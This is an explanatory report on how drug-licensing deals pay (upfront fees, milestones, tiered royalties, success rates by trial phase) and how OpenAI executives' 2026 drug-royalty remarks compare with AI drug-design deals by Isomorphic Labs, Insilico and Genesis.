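# OpenAI's drug royalty idea compared with existing AI drug-discovery deals

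## How drug deals pay

A company that helps discover a drug often hands it to a larger company, which runs the trials, wins approval and sells the drug. A contract divides the money between them. In January and February 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a version of this arrangement in which OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a share of what the resulting drugs earn. Software makers, research funders, owners of laboratory tools and, more recently, AI firms have made similar deals. The value of such a share depends heavily on how long a drug takes to reach the market and how likely it is to fail on the way.

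### From target to sales

Most drug discovery starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the standard sequence. Biologists first gather genetic or biochemical evidence that links the protein to the disease, then check that altering its activity would help. Chemists next look for a hit, a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. They improve the hit by making and testing new versions over many rounds, until one binds tightly, has little effect on other proteins, dissolves well and is not too toxic. The company then chooses a specific molecule to develop, called the drug candidate. The whole effort on one target, from first search to approval or abandonment, is called a programme.

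Few of the compounds screened against a drug target prove active. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* cites a laboratory screen against an opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds were active, about one in 5,600. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, estimated that getting from a target to a drug candidate takes up to 4.5 years. In a separate statement, it gave 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods and 12 to 18 months for its own programmes from 2021 to 2024, with 60 to 200 molecules made and tested in each. Insilico has a commercial interest in showing a wide gap between its methods and traditional ones. Even its longest estimate covers less than half of the time it takes to develop a drug.

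The candidate then goes through laboratory and animal tests (the nonclinical stage) and three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III repeats that test on a larger scale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results. The times, patient numbers and costs below are averages from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), estimated from trial contracts and FDA records from 2000 to 2018. The 68% success rate for the nonclinical stage comes from the same paper. The other success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline.

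| Stage | Months until the next step | Patients per trial | Cash cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31 | none | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase I | 17 | 51 | $7.1 million | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 27 | 235 | $21.0 million | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 26 | 630 | $89.3 million | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 16 | none | $2.6 million | 91.8% |

At these rates, 1,000 candidates entering nonclinical tests yield 680 that enter Phase I, about 320 that enter Phase II, 90 that enter Phase III and 45 approved drugs. The chance of approval from the start of Phase I is 6.7%, down from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis. Part of the decline may be healthy, since companies now look for signs of efficacy as early as Phase I and stop weak drugs sooner. Chancellor counts each drug-disease pair separately, so a molecule tried in several diseases has a somewhat better chance of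 approval for at least one of them.

The failure rate for drugs entering trials has stayed at roughly 80 to 91% since 1963, according to published figures that Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Need for NAMs*. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning the drug was unsafe, did not work or behaved badly in the body. Several of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and they use the 77% to argue for alternatives, but the overall failure rates they report are consistent with the commercial data.

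So far, AI has improved these odds only in Phase I. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reported that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year window, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II they did no better than their peers, and too few have reached the end of Phase III to judge. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target, and a well-made molecule still fails in Phase II if its target doesn't matter much in the disease.

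The table's figures add up to about seven years from the first human trial to approval. More recent measurements are longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took the industry 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports longer trials and a three-month increase in the gaps between them. A faster laboratory search would not shorten either. Filipova and colleagues cite an average of more than 13 years for the whole process, so a company that agreed a royalty at the start of a new search in 2026 would probably receive its first payment around 2040.

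Failures and the long wait for returns make early work a much larger share of a drug's cost than the cash spent on it suggests. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cash cost of one approved drug at $172.7 million, of which the nonclinical stage is 6.8%. Including the money spent on drugs that fail raises the cost to $515.8 million and the nonclinical share to 27%. Adding an 11% annual return on the money tied up raises them to $879.3 million and 40%. The nonclinical share grows because whoever funds early work pays for many failures per success and waits longest to get anything back. Other estimates of the total cost range from $314 million to $4.46 billion.

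### The forms of payment

A small biotechnology company that has found a promising molecule may license it to a large drug company, which gives the larger company the right to develop and sell the drug. *Effective Royalty Rates In Biopharma Alliances* (Edwards, 2024; first published in 2017) lists the payments that such contracts combine. These payments differ mainly in who bears the loss if the drug fails.

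An upfront payment is made by the large company when the parties sign, and the small company keeps it even if the drug fails. Research funding reimburses the small company for scientists and laboratory costs while the joint work lasts. The large company again bears the loss if the drug fails, but the small one may do little better than break even, and its scientists could have spent the time on a drug of their own.

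A milestone is a payment that falls due only if a named event occurs. Research milestones reward laboratory progress, such as the choice of a drug candidate. Regulatory milestones reward steps towards the market, such as dosing the first patient in a trial, applying to the regulator or winning approval. Many contracts and surveys call both kinds "development milestones". Sales milestones fall due when a drug's annual sales first pass a set level, say $1 billion. With milestones, how the companies share the loss depends on when the drug fails. If it fails in Phase II, the small company keeps its payments for the candidate and the start of trials but receives none for approval or sales. The large company loses everything it has paid so far, plus the cost of the trials. Research milestones fall due years before anyone knows whether the drug works in patients, so in practice they resemble a fee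 for good laboratory work.

A royalty is a percentage of a drug's net sales that the seller pays to someone else. Net sales are the seller's revenue after discounts, rebates and returns, and they can be far below sales at list price. Because the royalty is based on sales, not profit, the seller owes it even in a year when the drug loses money. Some contracts split profits instead, so the recipient also shares the costs. A failed drug has no sales, so a company that worked only for a royalty gets nothing back for what it put in.

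An equity stake is a shareholding whose value depends on the whole company rather than on one drug. The failure of one programme may barely move the share price if the company has nine others, but the shares may become almost worthless if it has none. A shareholder can often sell long before anyone knows whether the drug will succeed, while a royalty holder who wants to sell early must find a buyer for the royalty itself. The *2025 Year in Review* (2026) from Goodwin, a law firm that handles such contracts, surveyed more than 200 deals and found that the company taking the licence granted shares in 22% of them.

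A supplier that takes a royalty instead of its usual fee moves from one end of this range to the other. It gives up near-certain income for a royalty that, at the rates above, fewer than one candidate in twenty produces.

### Working out a tiered royalty

Most royalties are tiered: the percentage rises as annual sales pass set levels. Take a contract with a royalty of 5% on annual sales up to $500 million, 8% on the next $500 million and 10% on anything above that. In a year when the drug sells $1.2 billion:

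- the first $500 million yields $25 million
- the next $500 million yields $40 million
- the last $200 million yields $20 million

The total is $85 million, or about 7.1% of sales. As with income tax bands, each rate applies only to the sales within its own tier, so passing $1 billion does not raise the royalty on the first billion. The royalty on annual sales of $300 million is $15 million, or 5%, and on $3 billion it is $265 million, or 8.8%. The average rate approaches 10% as sales grow but never reaches it.

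Edwards calls this blended percentage the effective royalty rate and recommends using it to compare contracts, because the top rate can be misleading. In one of his examples, a contract with rates from 8% to 20% pays only 9.6% on sales of $500 million and 12.3% on sales of $1 billion. Outsiders can rarely calculate the effective rate for a real deal. Companies usually withhold the rates or describe them loosely, such as "high single-digit", and they black out the numbers in the contracts they file with regulators.

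### Why headline values mislead

Companies do publish a deal's headline value, the "up to" number that adds every possible milestone payment to the upfront payment. The bank J.P. Morgan counted $221.1 billion of announced value in drug licensing deals in the first three quarters of 2026, of which 6%, or roughly $13 billion, was upfront cash. For all of 2025, it counted more than $252 billion, with 7% upfront. The rest of the headline value depends on events that may never happen, as BioSpace cautioned when it reported the bank's figures for obesity drugs in *Obesity's explosive growth continues as Q1 deals exceed total 2025 value* (2026).

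Headline values are especially inflated in large deals that cover many programmes. AstraZeneca's agreement with the Chinese company CSPC covers eight programmes and has a headline value of $18.5 billion, of which $1.2 billion is upfront (IQVIA, 2026). All eight programmes would have to succeed for the deal to pay out in full. If each had an even chance, which is far better than the record for drugs entering Phase I, that would happen once in 256 tries. GSK's deal with Hengrui covers 12 programmes and pays $500 million upfront, about 4% of a possible $12 billion. Pfizer, by contrast, paid $1.25 billion upfront, or 21% of a possible $6 billion, for one 3SBio cancer drug that was already in human trials (IQVIA, 2026).

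For deals signed before human trials, Goodwin found a median headline value of $470 million in 2025. Upfront payments made up 3.7% of it, development milestones 33% and sales milestones 64%. A $470 million deal split this way would pay about $17 million at signing, $155 million if the drug got through trials and was approved, and $300 million only if it then sold very well. AI drug-discovery firms such as Recursion and Exscientia have so far collected only a small part of their headline values.

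Headline values normally leave out royalties, so although they are too high for a drug that fails, they can be far too low for one that succeeds. Goodwin's total, for example, includes only upfront payments and milestones. Under the tiered contract above, a drug that sold $1.2 billion a year for ten years would earn its royalty holder $850 million, none of which would appear in the announcement.

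### How royalty rates rise with the stage of the drug

Drug companies pay higher royalties for drugs that are closer to the market, because the original owner has spent more by then and the buyer faces less expense and risk. Edwards compared 1,359 contracts whose royalty terms he could read in full, most obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The table shows his average effective rates for worldwide licences between companies, at annual sales of $500 million.

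| Stage when the parties signed | Signed 1997–2006 | Signed 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Lead molecule | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Preclinical | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Phase I or II | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Phase III | 17.8% | 14.4% |

Some of the later averages are based on only eight or nine contracts, which is probably why discovery deals appear to pay more than lead-molecule deals in the second column. The overall rise is clear in both periods.

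According to Goodwin's more recent figures, the median royalty in 2025 for early-stage contracts, those signed during discovery or preclinical work, was 4.5% in the lowest tier and 8% in the highest. For drugs already in human trials, the medians were 9.3% and 13%. All four had fallen since 2024, when the early-stage medians were 5% and 10%, the same as the lowest and highest rates in the worked example.

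As a drug advances through development, its royalty rate rises much more slowly than its odds of success. On Chancellor's figures, a drug entering Phase III has about a 50% chance of approval, more than seven times the chance of one entering Phase I. In Edwards's later contracts, however, the Phase III royalty is only about twice the preclinical one. Buyers make up part of the difference with larger upfront and milestone payments. An early royalty is still worth far less today than its percentage might suggest, because it is less likely to pay out and would pay later.

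Rates also vary by type of contributor. Universities, which typically license early discoveries, averaged about 3.4% in the 2007–2016 contracts, and companies that granted non-exclusive rights, so they could license the same thing to others, averaged about 4.2%. Neither Edwards nor Goodwin gives a separate rate for suppliers that provide software or computing and own no rights in the drug.

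## What OpenAI's executives proposed and what OpenAI has done since

OpenAI supplies software and computing and owns no rights in the drugs its customers develop. Between 18 January and 3 February 2026, Sarah Friar and Sam Altman made four public statements about taking a share of what AI helps customers discover. They described a somewhat different deal each time, and OpenAI has not announced one since.

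### What Friar and Altman said

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, posted on OpenAI's website on 18 January, Friar (2026) argued that the company's income should grow with the value its customers get from AI. She listed its existing sources of income, including subscriptions, usage fees for developers and, more recently, advertising. She predicted new kinds of contract in scientific research, drug discovery, energy and financial modelling: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." IP is intellectual property, which for a drug mostly means patents.

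This was the firmest of the statements but also the vaguest. Outcome-based pricing does not have to involve a royalty. It could mean a fee due when a project produces a drug candidate, and drug companies have long paid such fees as research milestones.

The next day OpenAI released an episode of its podcast, *State of the AI Industry* (2026), in which Friar appeared with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company. She gave the example of OpenAI licensing its technology to a drug company. If the company had a breakthrough and the drug took off, she said, "we get a license portion of all its sales". She called this "great alignment for us with our customer". She also described it as a longer-term idea, to come after commerce and advertising, which OpenAI was only beginning to think about.

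On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar suggested that OpenAI might accept as payment a licence "to the drug that is discovered", according to dig.watch's transcript, *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026). On the podcast, she had instead described OpenAI granting a licence to its software. She was comparing OpenAI's business to a Rubik's cube at Davos and seems to have been improvising, so she may well have meant the same thing both times.

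The Information, a technology news site whose chief executive had chaired the panel, reported the remark and said in its headline that OpenAI "plans" to take a cut of customers' discoveries, though Friar had not described a plan. It also interpreted the licence as a share of profits. On the podcast Friar had spoken of sales, and a drug can have sales in years when it makes no profit.

Some reports suggested that OpenAI would claim a share of discoveries made by individual users, entrepreneurs and scientists. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this on X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he explained that Friar had been referring to large organisations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. He said OpenAI was open to the idea but was not doing it, and that any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company, "not something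 that would impact individual users". According to Weil, the interest had come from customers, which Friar had not said.

Altman gave the fullest version on 3 February, in an interview at Cisco's AI conference in San Francisco. He said OpenAI might invest in or subsidise firms that use its models heavily to look for drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). It could cover the cost of the models and then "get some royalty". Briefly's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities* reports that Altman imagined billions of dollars of inference (running trained models) to cure diseases, and said OpenAI might "pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company". He said science at this level would need so much capital that "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some of ...". He also said OpenAI was not doing this yet.

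Altman limited the proposal to work so expensive that customers could not pay for it alone, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reported. He also said that OpenAI would not charge royalties to customers who merely use its models through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the models. The second limit comes from GMT8 Press' *OpenAI digs into the pharmaceutical new battlefield*, a rewritten version of the Bloomberg story, but it fits with what Weil had said. Together, these limits would exclude most drug companies that now pay for OpenAI's models. The journalist Reed Albergotti missed both limits in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (2026), which described the idea as free software for biotechnology companies and predicted that it would fail.

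### Four different deals

OpenAI's executives have described at least four arrangements: a share of sales, subsidised AI use in return for a royalty, direct investment, and a licence to the drug. These would leave OpenAI in very different positions if a drug failed. Suppose a drug company uses $20 million worth of AI, at OpenAI's normal prices, in a programme that produces one drug candidate.

On the podcast, Friar described OpenAI taking a share of sales, but she did not say whether the drug company would still pay the $20 million. If it did, OpenAI would get the royalty on top of that fee and risk nothing. The drug company would be paying twice for the same service and would presumably want a discount.

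Under Altman's subsidy, OpenAI would give up the $20 million and recover it only if the drug sells. At the rates given earlier, about one in 22 candidates that enter nonclinical tests wins approval. To break even, OpenAI's income from each approved drug would therefore have to cover that drug's AI bill and those of about 21 failed candidates, plus the bills for any programmes that never produced a candidate.

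Direct investment could mean funding a single project, which would carry much the same risk as the subsidy, or buying shares in the drug company, which would spread the risk across all of the company's programmes. OpenAI already owns a stake in one business that uses its models, Thrive Holdings, which buys and runs service companies.

A licence to the drug is the oddest of the four, because it would normally let OpenAI make and sell the drug, and OpenAI has no factories or sales force for medicines. It would have to pass the rights to another drug company, which might then compete with OpenAI's own customer. The Information's interpretation makes more commercial sense, but partners who split profits usually split costs too, so OpenAI might have to pay for part of the trials.

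Friar had already said at Davos that she was proud of OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, which lets OpenAI acquire almost 11% of AMD if it buys enough chips. She described that deal, like the drug royalty, as a way to align the two companies' interests. OpenAI is AMD's customer, but under a drug royalty it would be the supplier and share in its customer's growth.

### How much computing, and at what price

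Altman's "billions" would make OpenAI's contribution far larger than what a drug company normally spends on early research. A billion dollars of computing is nearly six times the average cash cost of an approved drug in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate. A company contributing that much would probably be the programme's largest funder, ahead of the partner running the trials. It could reasonably ask for a much higher royalty than the 4.5% to 8% that Goodwin found in typical early-stage licences. If OpenAI contributed only $20 million of computing, even a 4.5% royalty might seem generous.

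The partners would also have to agree on what the computing was worth. One measure is the revenue OpenAI would give up by not selling it. In her blog post, Friar reported about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and year-end annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. That is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, so a drug project that used 100 megawatts for a year would displace about $1 billion of sales, if OpenAI could have sold the capacity at its average rate. Friar said throughout January that OpenAI was short of computing, so this is a fair estimate for early 2026. If OpenAI later had spare capacity, the same project would cost it little more than electricity and upkeep.

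List prices would be a poor guide because they fall so quickly. Friar said at Davos that a million tokens (the word fragments AI firms use to measure usage) cost about $33 with GPT-4 and nine cents with GPT-5 mini a little over two years later. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so the comparison overstates the decline, but even a much slower decline would matter in a 15-year contract. If a drug company gave up 5% of sales for $100 million of AI use, the same work might cost $10 million by the time its drug reached Phase II.

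A royalty would do little to help OpenAI pay for computing, which was the problem Friar was discussing. She said on the podcast that OpenAI had to decide immediately on capacity for 2028, 2029 and 2030. A royalty on a new drug search would probably start to pay about a decade too late for that. Until then, OpenAI would need other income to cover its side of the deal, unless it sold the royalty early to an investor.

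### The terms left open

None of the statements comes close to a contract. The table compares Friar's two examples with Altman's.

| Term | Friar, podcast | Friar, Davos | Altman, Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI provides | A licence to its technology | Technology used to discover a drug | The cost of AI use, or investment |
| What OpenAI receives | A portion of "all its sales" | A licence to the drug | "Some royalty" |
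| Rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trigger | A breakthrough drug that "takes off" | A drug is discovered | The partner makes a discovery |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who owns the drug | Not stated | Not stated, though OpenAI would hold a licence | Not stated |
| Right to audit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who pays for trials | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
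| Which customers | Drug companies that license the technology | Not stated | Those whose work is too costly to fund alone; not ordinary API users |

OpenAI's executives gave no royalty rate, but some of the other missing terms, such as duration, could matter as much. A 1% royalty on a drug that sells $1 billion a year yields $50 million over five years and $120 million over twelve. Drug licences commonly run until the main patents expire or for a fixed period after launch, and the executives mentioned neither.

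The trigger for a royalty is harder to define for an AI supplier than for a company that licenses out a molecule, where both sides can tell whether the drug on sale contains it. A general AI model might have designed the molecule, or it might only have summarised some papers for a chemist who did. If any use counted, OpenAI could have a claim on almost everything in a partner's laboratory. If only the design of the final molecule counted, the partner could avoid paying by having a chemist change the molecule slightly. The same problem has come up in contracts for other research tools.

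Audit rights, which let the royalty recipient inspect the seller's books, would help OpenAI check sales but not whether the royalty had been triggered. To check that, OpenAI would need both its own records of how much the partner had used the models and the partner's laboratory records of which molecule came out of the work. Drug companies guard laboratory records closely, so access to them might be one of the harder clauses to negotiate.

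Under OpenAI's standard terms, customers own the output of its models, so OpenAI would need a separate agreement to have any claim on a drug. This is consistent with Weil's insistence on custom contracts.

Who pays for a drug's trials also determines who controls the drug. Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs for the three trial phases add up to about $117 million. If the drug company pays all of that, it will also decide whether to continue, and it may drop a promising drug because a rival got there first or the market looks too small. For this reason, licensing contracts often require the developer to make reasonable efforts to develop the drug. Without such a clause, a royalty holder could receive nothing from a drug that worked.

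### OpenAI's business with drug companies

OpenAI had worked with drug companies well before its executives raised the idea of a royalty. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* lists earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio, all meant to speed up drug development. None of them is known to include a royalty. Weil and Altman both said in early 2026 that OpenAI had no royalty arrangements, which almost rules one out.

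In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, its first series of models built for a single field, covering biology, chemistry and drug discovery. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated it on 3 June and opened the preview version to eligible organisations worldwide, and that the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk was among those joining. The new version can draw on more than 50 public scientific databases. On OpenAI's test of long genomics analyses, it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, the company's general model at the time.

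On OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, the specialised model GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. This narrow gap would have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position if it had sought a royalty on GPT-Rosalind, because a drug company could have done nearly as well with GPT-5.5 through the API, where Altman had reportedly ruled out royalties.

So far, the published uses of Rosalind look nothing like the vast computing projects Altman described. In October, OpenAI worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from mouse brains in which scientists had disrupted 1,947 genes linked to disease. Nearly 2,000 AI agents analyzed the results from about 7.7 million cells in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). A single agent would have needed about 1,000 hours. The agents proposed biological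 explanations that scientists still have to test in the laboratory. Work like this helps biologists choose a target, years before anyone has a molecule to patent, and a customer could probably afford it without a subsidy. OpenAI has disclosed no claim on drugs that might come from the work.

OpenAI gives some laboratories free AI use but has announced no royalty in return. Qualifying laboratories at American universities can have up to 30 free Rosalind accounts for up to a year, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026). This small subsidy resembles an ordinary free trial, which might bring in paying customers later. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to the model for work on biological threats,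 also with no disclosed royalty.

On 20 October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up that makes AI agents for managing drug development. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reported that the agents monitor studies, track timelines and flag likely delays. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would combine Orchestra's staff and technology with Rosalind to help scientists with the work that turns a discovery into a treatment. Neither side disclosed the price. AiSeek put Orchestra's earlier funding at about $20 million.

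Orchestra sells software to drug companies, and the announced purchase did not include any drug or royalty. The purchase does take OpenAI further into the years of development after a discovery, which make up most of the wait for a royalty. Software of this kind could also help a company collect milestone payments, because it records when a trial starts or is delayed. OpenAI has not suggested using it for that, and customers might object if it did.

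If OpenAI has an unannounced royalty deal, it is most likely with Novo Nordisk. Novo, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, agreed in April to use OpenAI's technology in its research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and eventually across the whole company. The Daily Upside asked both companies whether the deal followed Friar's licensing model, and neither replied. In October, *Novo Nordisk (NYSE: NVO) Expands AI Drug Discovery Push Through OpenAI's Rosalind Platform* (Prior, 2026) reported that Novo had deepened its use of Rosalind in drug discovery, but no payment terms emerged then either.

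An ordinary software contract still seems more likely. Much of what Novo is buying will help run factories and sell existing medicines, and a royalty on new drugs would be a strange way to charge for that. Novo also uses Anthropic's models, which would make it harder to credit a discovery to OpenAI. OpenAI had good reason to prefer regular fees, since business customers were bringing in 40% of its revenue by April and it expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year.

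By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced a royalty agreement with a drug company, or an investment in one in return for a share of that company's discoveries. A private contract could still contain such a term. But drug companies that agree to pay royalties usually say so when they announce a deal, even if they keep the rate secret, and Novo has not said it will pay any.

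## What Isomorphic Labs, Insilico and Genesis are paid for designing drugs

Some AI firms already have rights to royalties on drugs they help design. In the usual deal, a drug company pays the AI firm at signing, promises milestone payments and a royalty, and takes over any promising molecule for trials. Isomorphic Labs, Insilico Medicine and Genesis Molecular AI have all signed deals of this kind since 2024. In each of these deals whose terms are public, the drug company pays first, whereas under Altman's proposal OpenAI would cover the AI costs and wait for its return.

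### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched Isomorphic in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis leads both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold. Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships on 7 January 2024, both for small molecules, the type of drug in most pills.

Eli Lilly agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs $45 million in cash upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). It would also pay a tiered royalty on net sales, rising to "low double digits", which usually means a little over 10%. The deal covers several targets, but the companies did not say how many. The heading of Isomorphic's announcement gave $1.7 billion as the value of the whole deal, while the text gave that figure for milestones alone. The upfront payment is 2.6% of the total either way.

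The Novartis deal is easier to break down because it specified the number of targets. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced the same day that Novartis would pay $37.5 million upfront for work on three targets, or $12.5 million each, and fund some research costs. Milestones could add $1.2 billion, an average of $400 million per target. The upfront payment is 3.0% of the headline value. The royalty starts in the mid-single digits and rises to the low double digits.

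These royalties are close to Goodwin's 2024 medians for early-stage contracts, which rise from 5% to 10%. Many of those contracts probably included a molecule that the seller had already made. Isomorphic offered its models, scientists and computing for a search that had not begun, so at least two large drug companies were willing to pay an ordinary royalty for design work alone.

Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued the two partnerships at nearly $3 billion excluding royalties, of which only $82.5 million was guaranteed. In February 2025 the company and Novartis added up to three more programmes "on the same financial terms" (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). The company did not say whether Novartis made a second upfront payment. If the original payment was priced per target, three more programmes would bring another $37.5 million.

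Johnson & Johnson joined Isomorphic's partners in January 2026 with a deal that also covers antibodies and other large molecules. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave no financial terms but said that it makes the predictions and designs by computer, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and is responsible for moving the programmes forward.

Isomorphic's most recent partner is MSD, known as Merck in the United States and Canada. Their deal, announced on 19 November 2026, covers a single cancer target. MSD will pay an undisclosed sum upfront, then milestone payments and a tiered royalty, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). MSD will also supply data for Isomorphic's design software and is responsible for preclinical work, human trials, manufacturing and sales.

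Isomorphic also has an option to pay part of the development costs in return for a higher royalty. If it funded a quarter of the three trial phases, it would pay about $29 million for a drug that got through all of them, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs. The companies have not said what share Isomorphic could fund, how much the royalty would rise or when it would have to decide.

This option is the closest any of the three firms comes to Altman's description of OpenAI as an investor. Isomorphic gets its upfront payment first and can later put money back into a drug it knows well, probably when there is a specific molecule and some test results. OpenAI would invest earlier, paying for the search before there was a molecule to judge.

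In both 2024 announcements, Hassabis listed "access to massive computing power" among Isomorphic's contributions to the partnerships. Partners' fees are unlikely to cover all of that computing. Two days before the MSD deal, Isomorphic raised $5 billion from Alphabet, Sequoia Capital and other investors, as Robinson reported in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026). That is about 60 times the combined upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis. The money will also pay for Isomorphic's own drugs, so it is not simply a subsidy to partners. Still, Isomorphic's investors already do part of what Altman proposed by funding expensive computing years before any drug could repay it.

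No drug from these partnerships is close to earning a royalty. In November 2026, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Isomorphic was reporting good preclinical results from partnered programmes and preparing to move its drugs towards human trials. It may have collected some research milestone payments by then, but has not published the amounts.

### Insilico and Lilly

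Insilico both develops its own drugs and designs them for others. In March 2026 it signed a deal with Lilly worth up to about $2.75 billion, of which $115 million, or 4.2%, is upfront. Insilico said it would also receive tiered royalties but gave no rates.

Lilly bought an exclusive worldwide licence to develop, make and sell a group of oral drugs that Insilico already had in preclinical development. The deal also covers new design work, in several programmes that the two companies will run on targets Lilly selects. Insilico calls the contract an "out-licensing and R&D collaboration agreement" on its website.

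Neither company has said how the upfront payment divides between the two parts, and BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* noted that they gave no breakdown of the milestones either. Using the Novartis deal's $12.5 million per target as a rough guide, four new searches would account for $50 million of the $115 million and leave $65 million for the existing drugs. Lilly may have chosen more or fewer targets, but the existing drugs probably account for a good part of the price.

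For the existing drugs, Insilico had chosen the targets and paid for the chemistry, including the molecules that didn't work. Lilly could look at laboratory data before it signed. OpenAI has no molecules to license, so only the new programmes resemble what it might do, and Insilico's $115 million is more than Lilly would pay for those alone.

The licence covers only "certain indications" (diseases or uses), which the companies have not named. Insilico may therefore have kept the right to develop some of the same molecules for other diseases. If it did, it could earn from them twice, though Lilly would presumably want protection against a rival version of its own drug.

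Lilly licensed Insilico's software in 2023 and agreed a $100 million partnership in November 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech* (2026). It had known the technology for about three years when it committed $115 million upfront in this deal. Most of OpenAI's pharmaceutical customers are still at something like Lilly's first step, buying access to software.

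The upfront payment matters a great deal to a company of Insilico's size. Its 2025 revenue was $56 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* (2026), so Lilly's $115 million equalled about two years' revenue. Insilico signed 14 deals in roughly the first half of 2026, with a combined headline value above $7 billion, but The Bamboo Works' *Insilico revenue soars* (2026), which reported the total, cautioned that income from such deals is uneven. Such a company could hardly afford to work for a royalty alone.

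A reported upfront figure can include money that is not certain. According to pharmaphorum, the French company Servier agreed in January 2026 to pay Insilico $32 million upfront in an $888 million cancer deal. But Insilico described the $32 million as "upfront payment and near-term milestone payments", so some of it depends on early results and the upfront share of the deal is below 3.6%.

### Genesis and Incyte

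Genesis, a private company based near San Francisco, makes GEMS, a set of AI models that design small molecules and predict how they will behave. Its partner Incyte is an American drug company that sells treatments for cancer and inflammatory disease. In their first deal, in February 2025, Incyte paid $30 million upfront for work on two targets of its choice, with up to $295 million in milestone payments for each, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), the law firm that advised Incyte. Incyte could add a third target for a further fee.

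In May 2026 the companies agreed a much larger deal covering at least five new targets, again selected by Incyte. Incyte (2026) put the upfront payment at $120 million, made up of $80 million in cash for the collaboration and $40 million for shares in Genesis. Genesis can spend both sums, but its existing owners gave up part of the company in return for the $40 million. Neither side has disclosed the size of Incyte's stake or the price per share.

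Milestone payments could reach $232 million for each programme, or $1.16 billion for five. Genesis would collect the full amount only if the drugs won approval for several diseases in the major markets and their combined peak sales passed agreed levels. It would also receive royalties, at rates the companies have not published. Incyte can add more targets, and The Pharma Letter's *Incyte and Genesis expand molecular AI collaboration* (2026) put the possible value at about $5 billion for up to 20. The five-target figure is more useful because the other 15 targets are not yet programmes.

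The price per target changed less than the totals did. Upfront cash per target rose from $15 million to $16 million, while the maximum milestone payments fell by about a fifth. Counting the shares, Genesis now gets $24 million per target at signing. It seems to have traded smaller payments for success for more money now, which would make sense for a firm with large computing bills. Incyte has not explained the change, and differences between the targets could also account for it.

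Incyte has promised to help pay those computing bills directly, through recurring research funding for training Genesis's models and for inference. This funding is on top of the $120 million, and its amount is not public. The arrangement is the reverse of Altman's proposal, because Genesis still gets a royalty even though its customer is paying for at least some of the computing.

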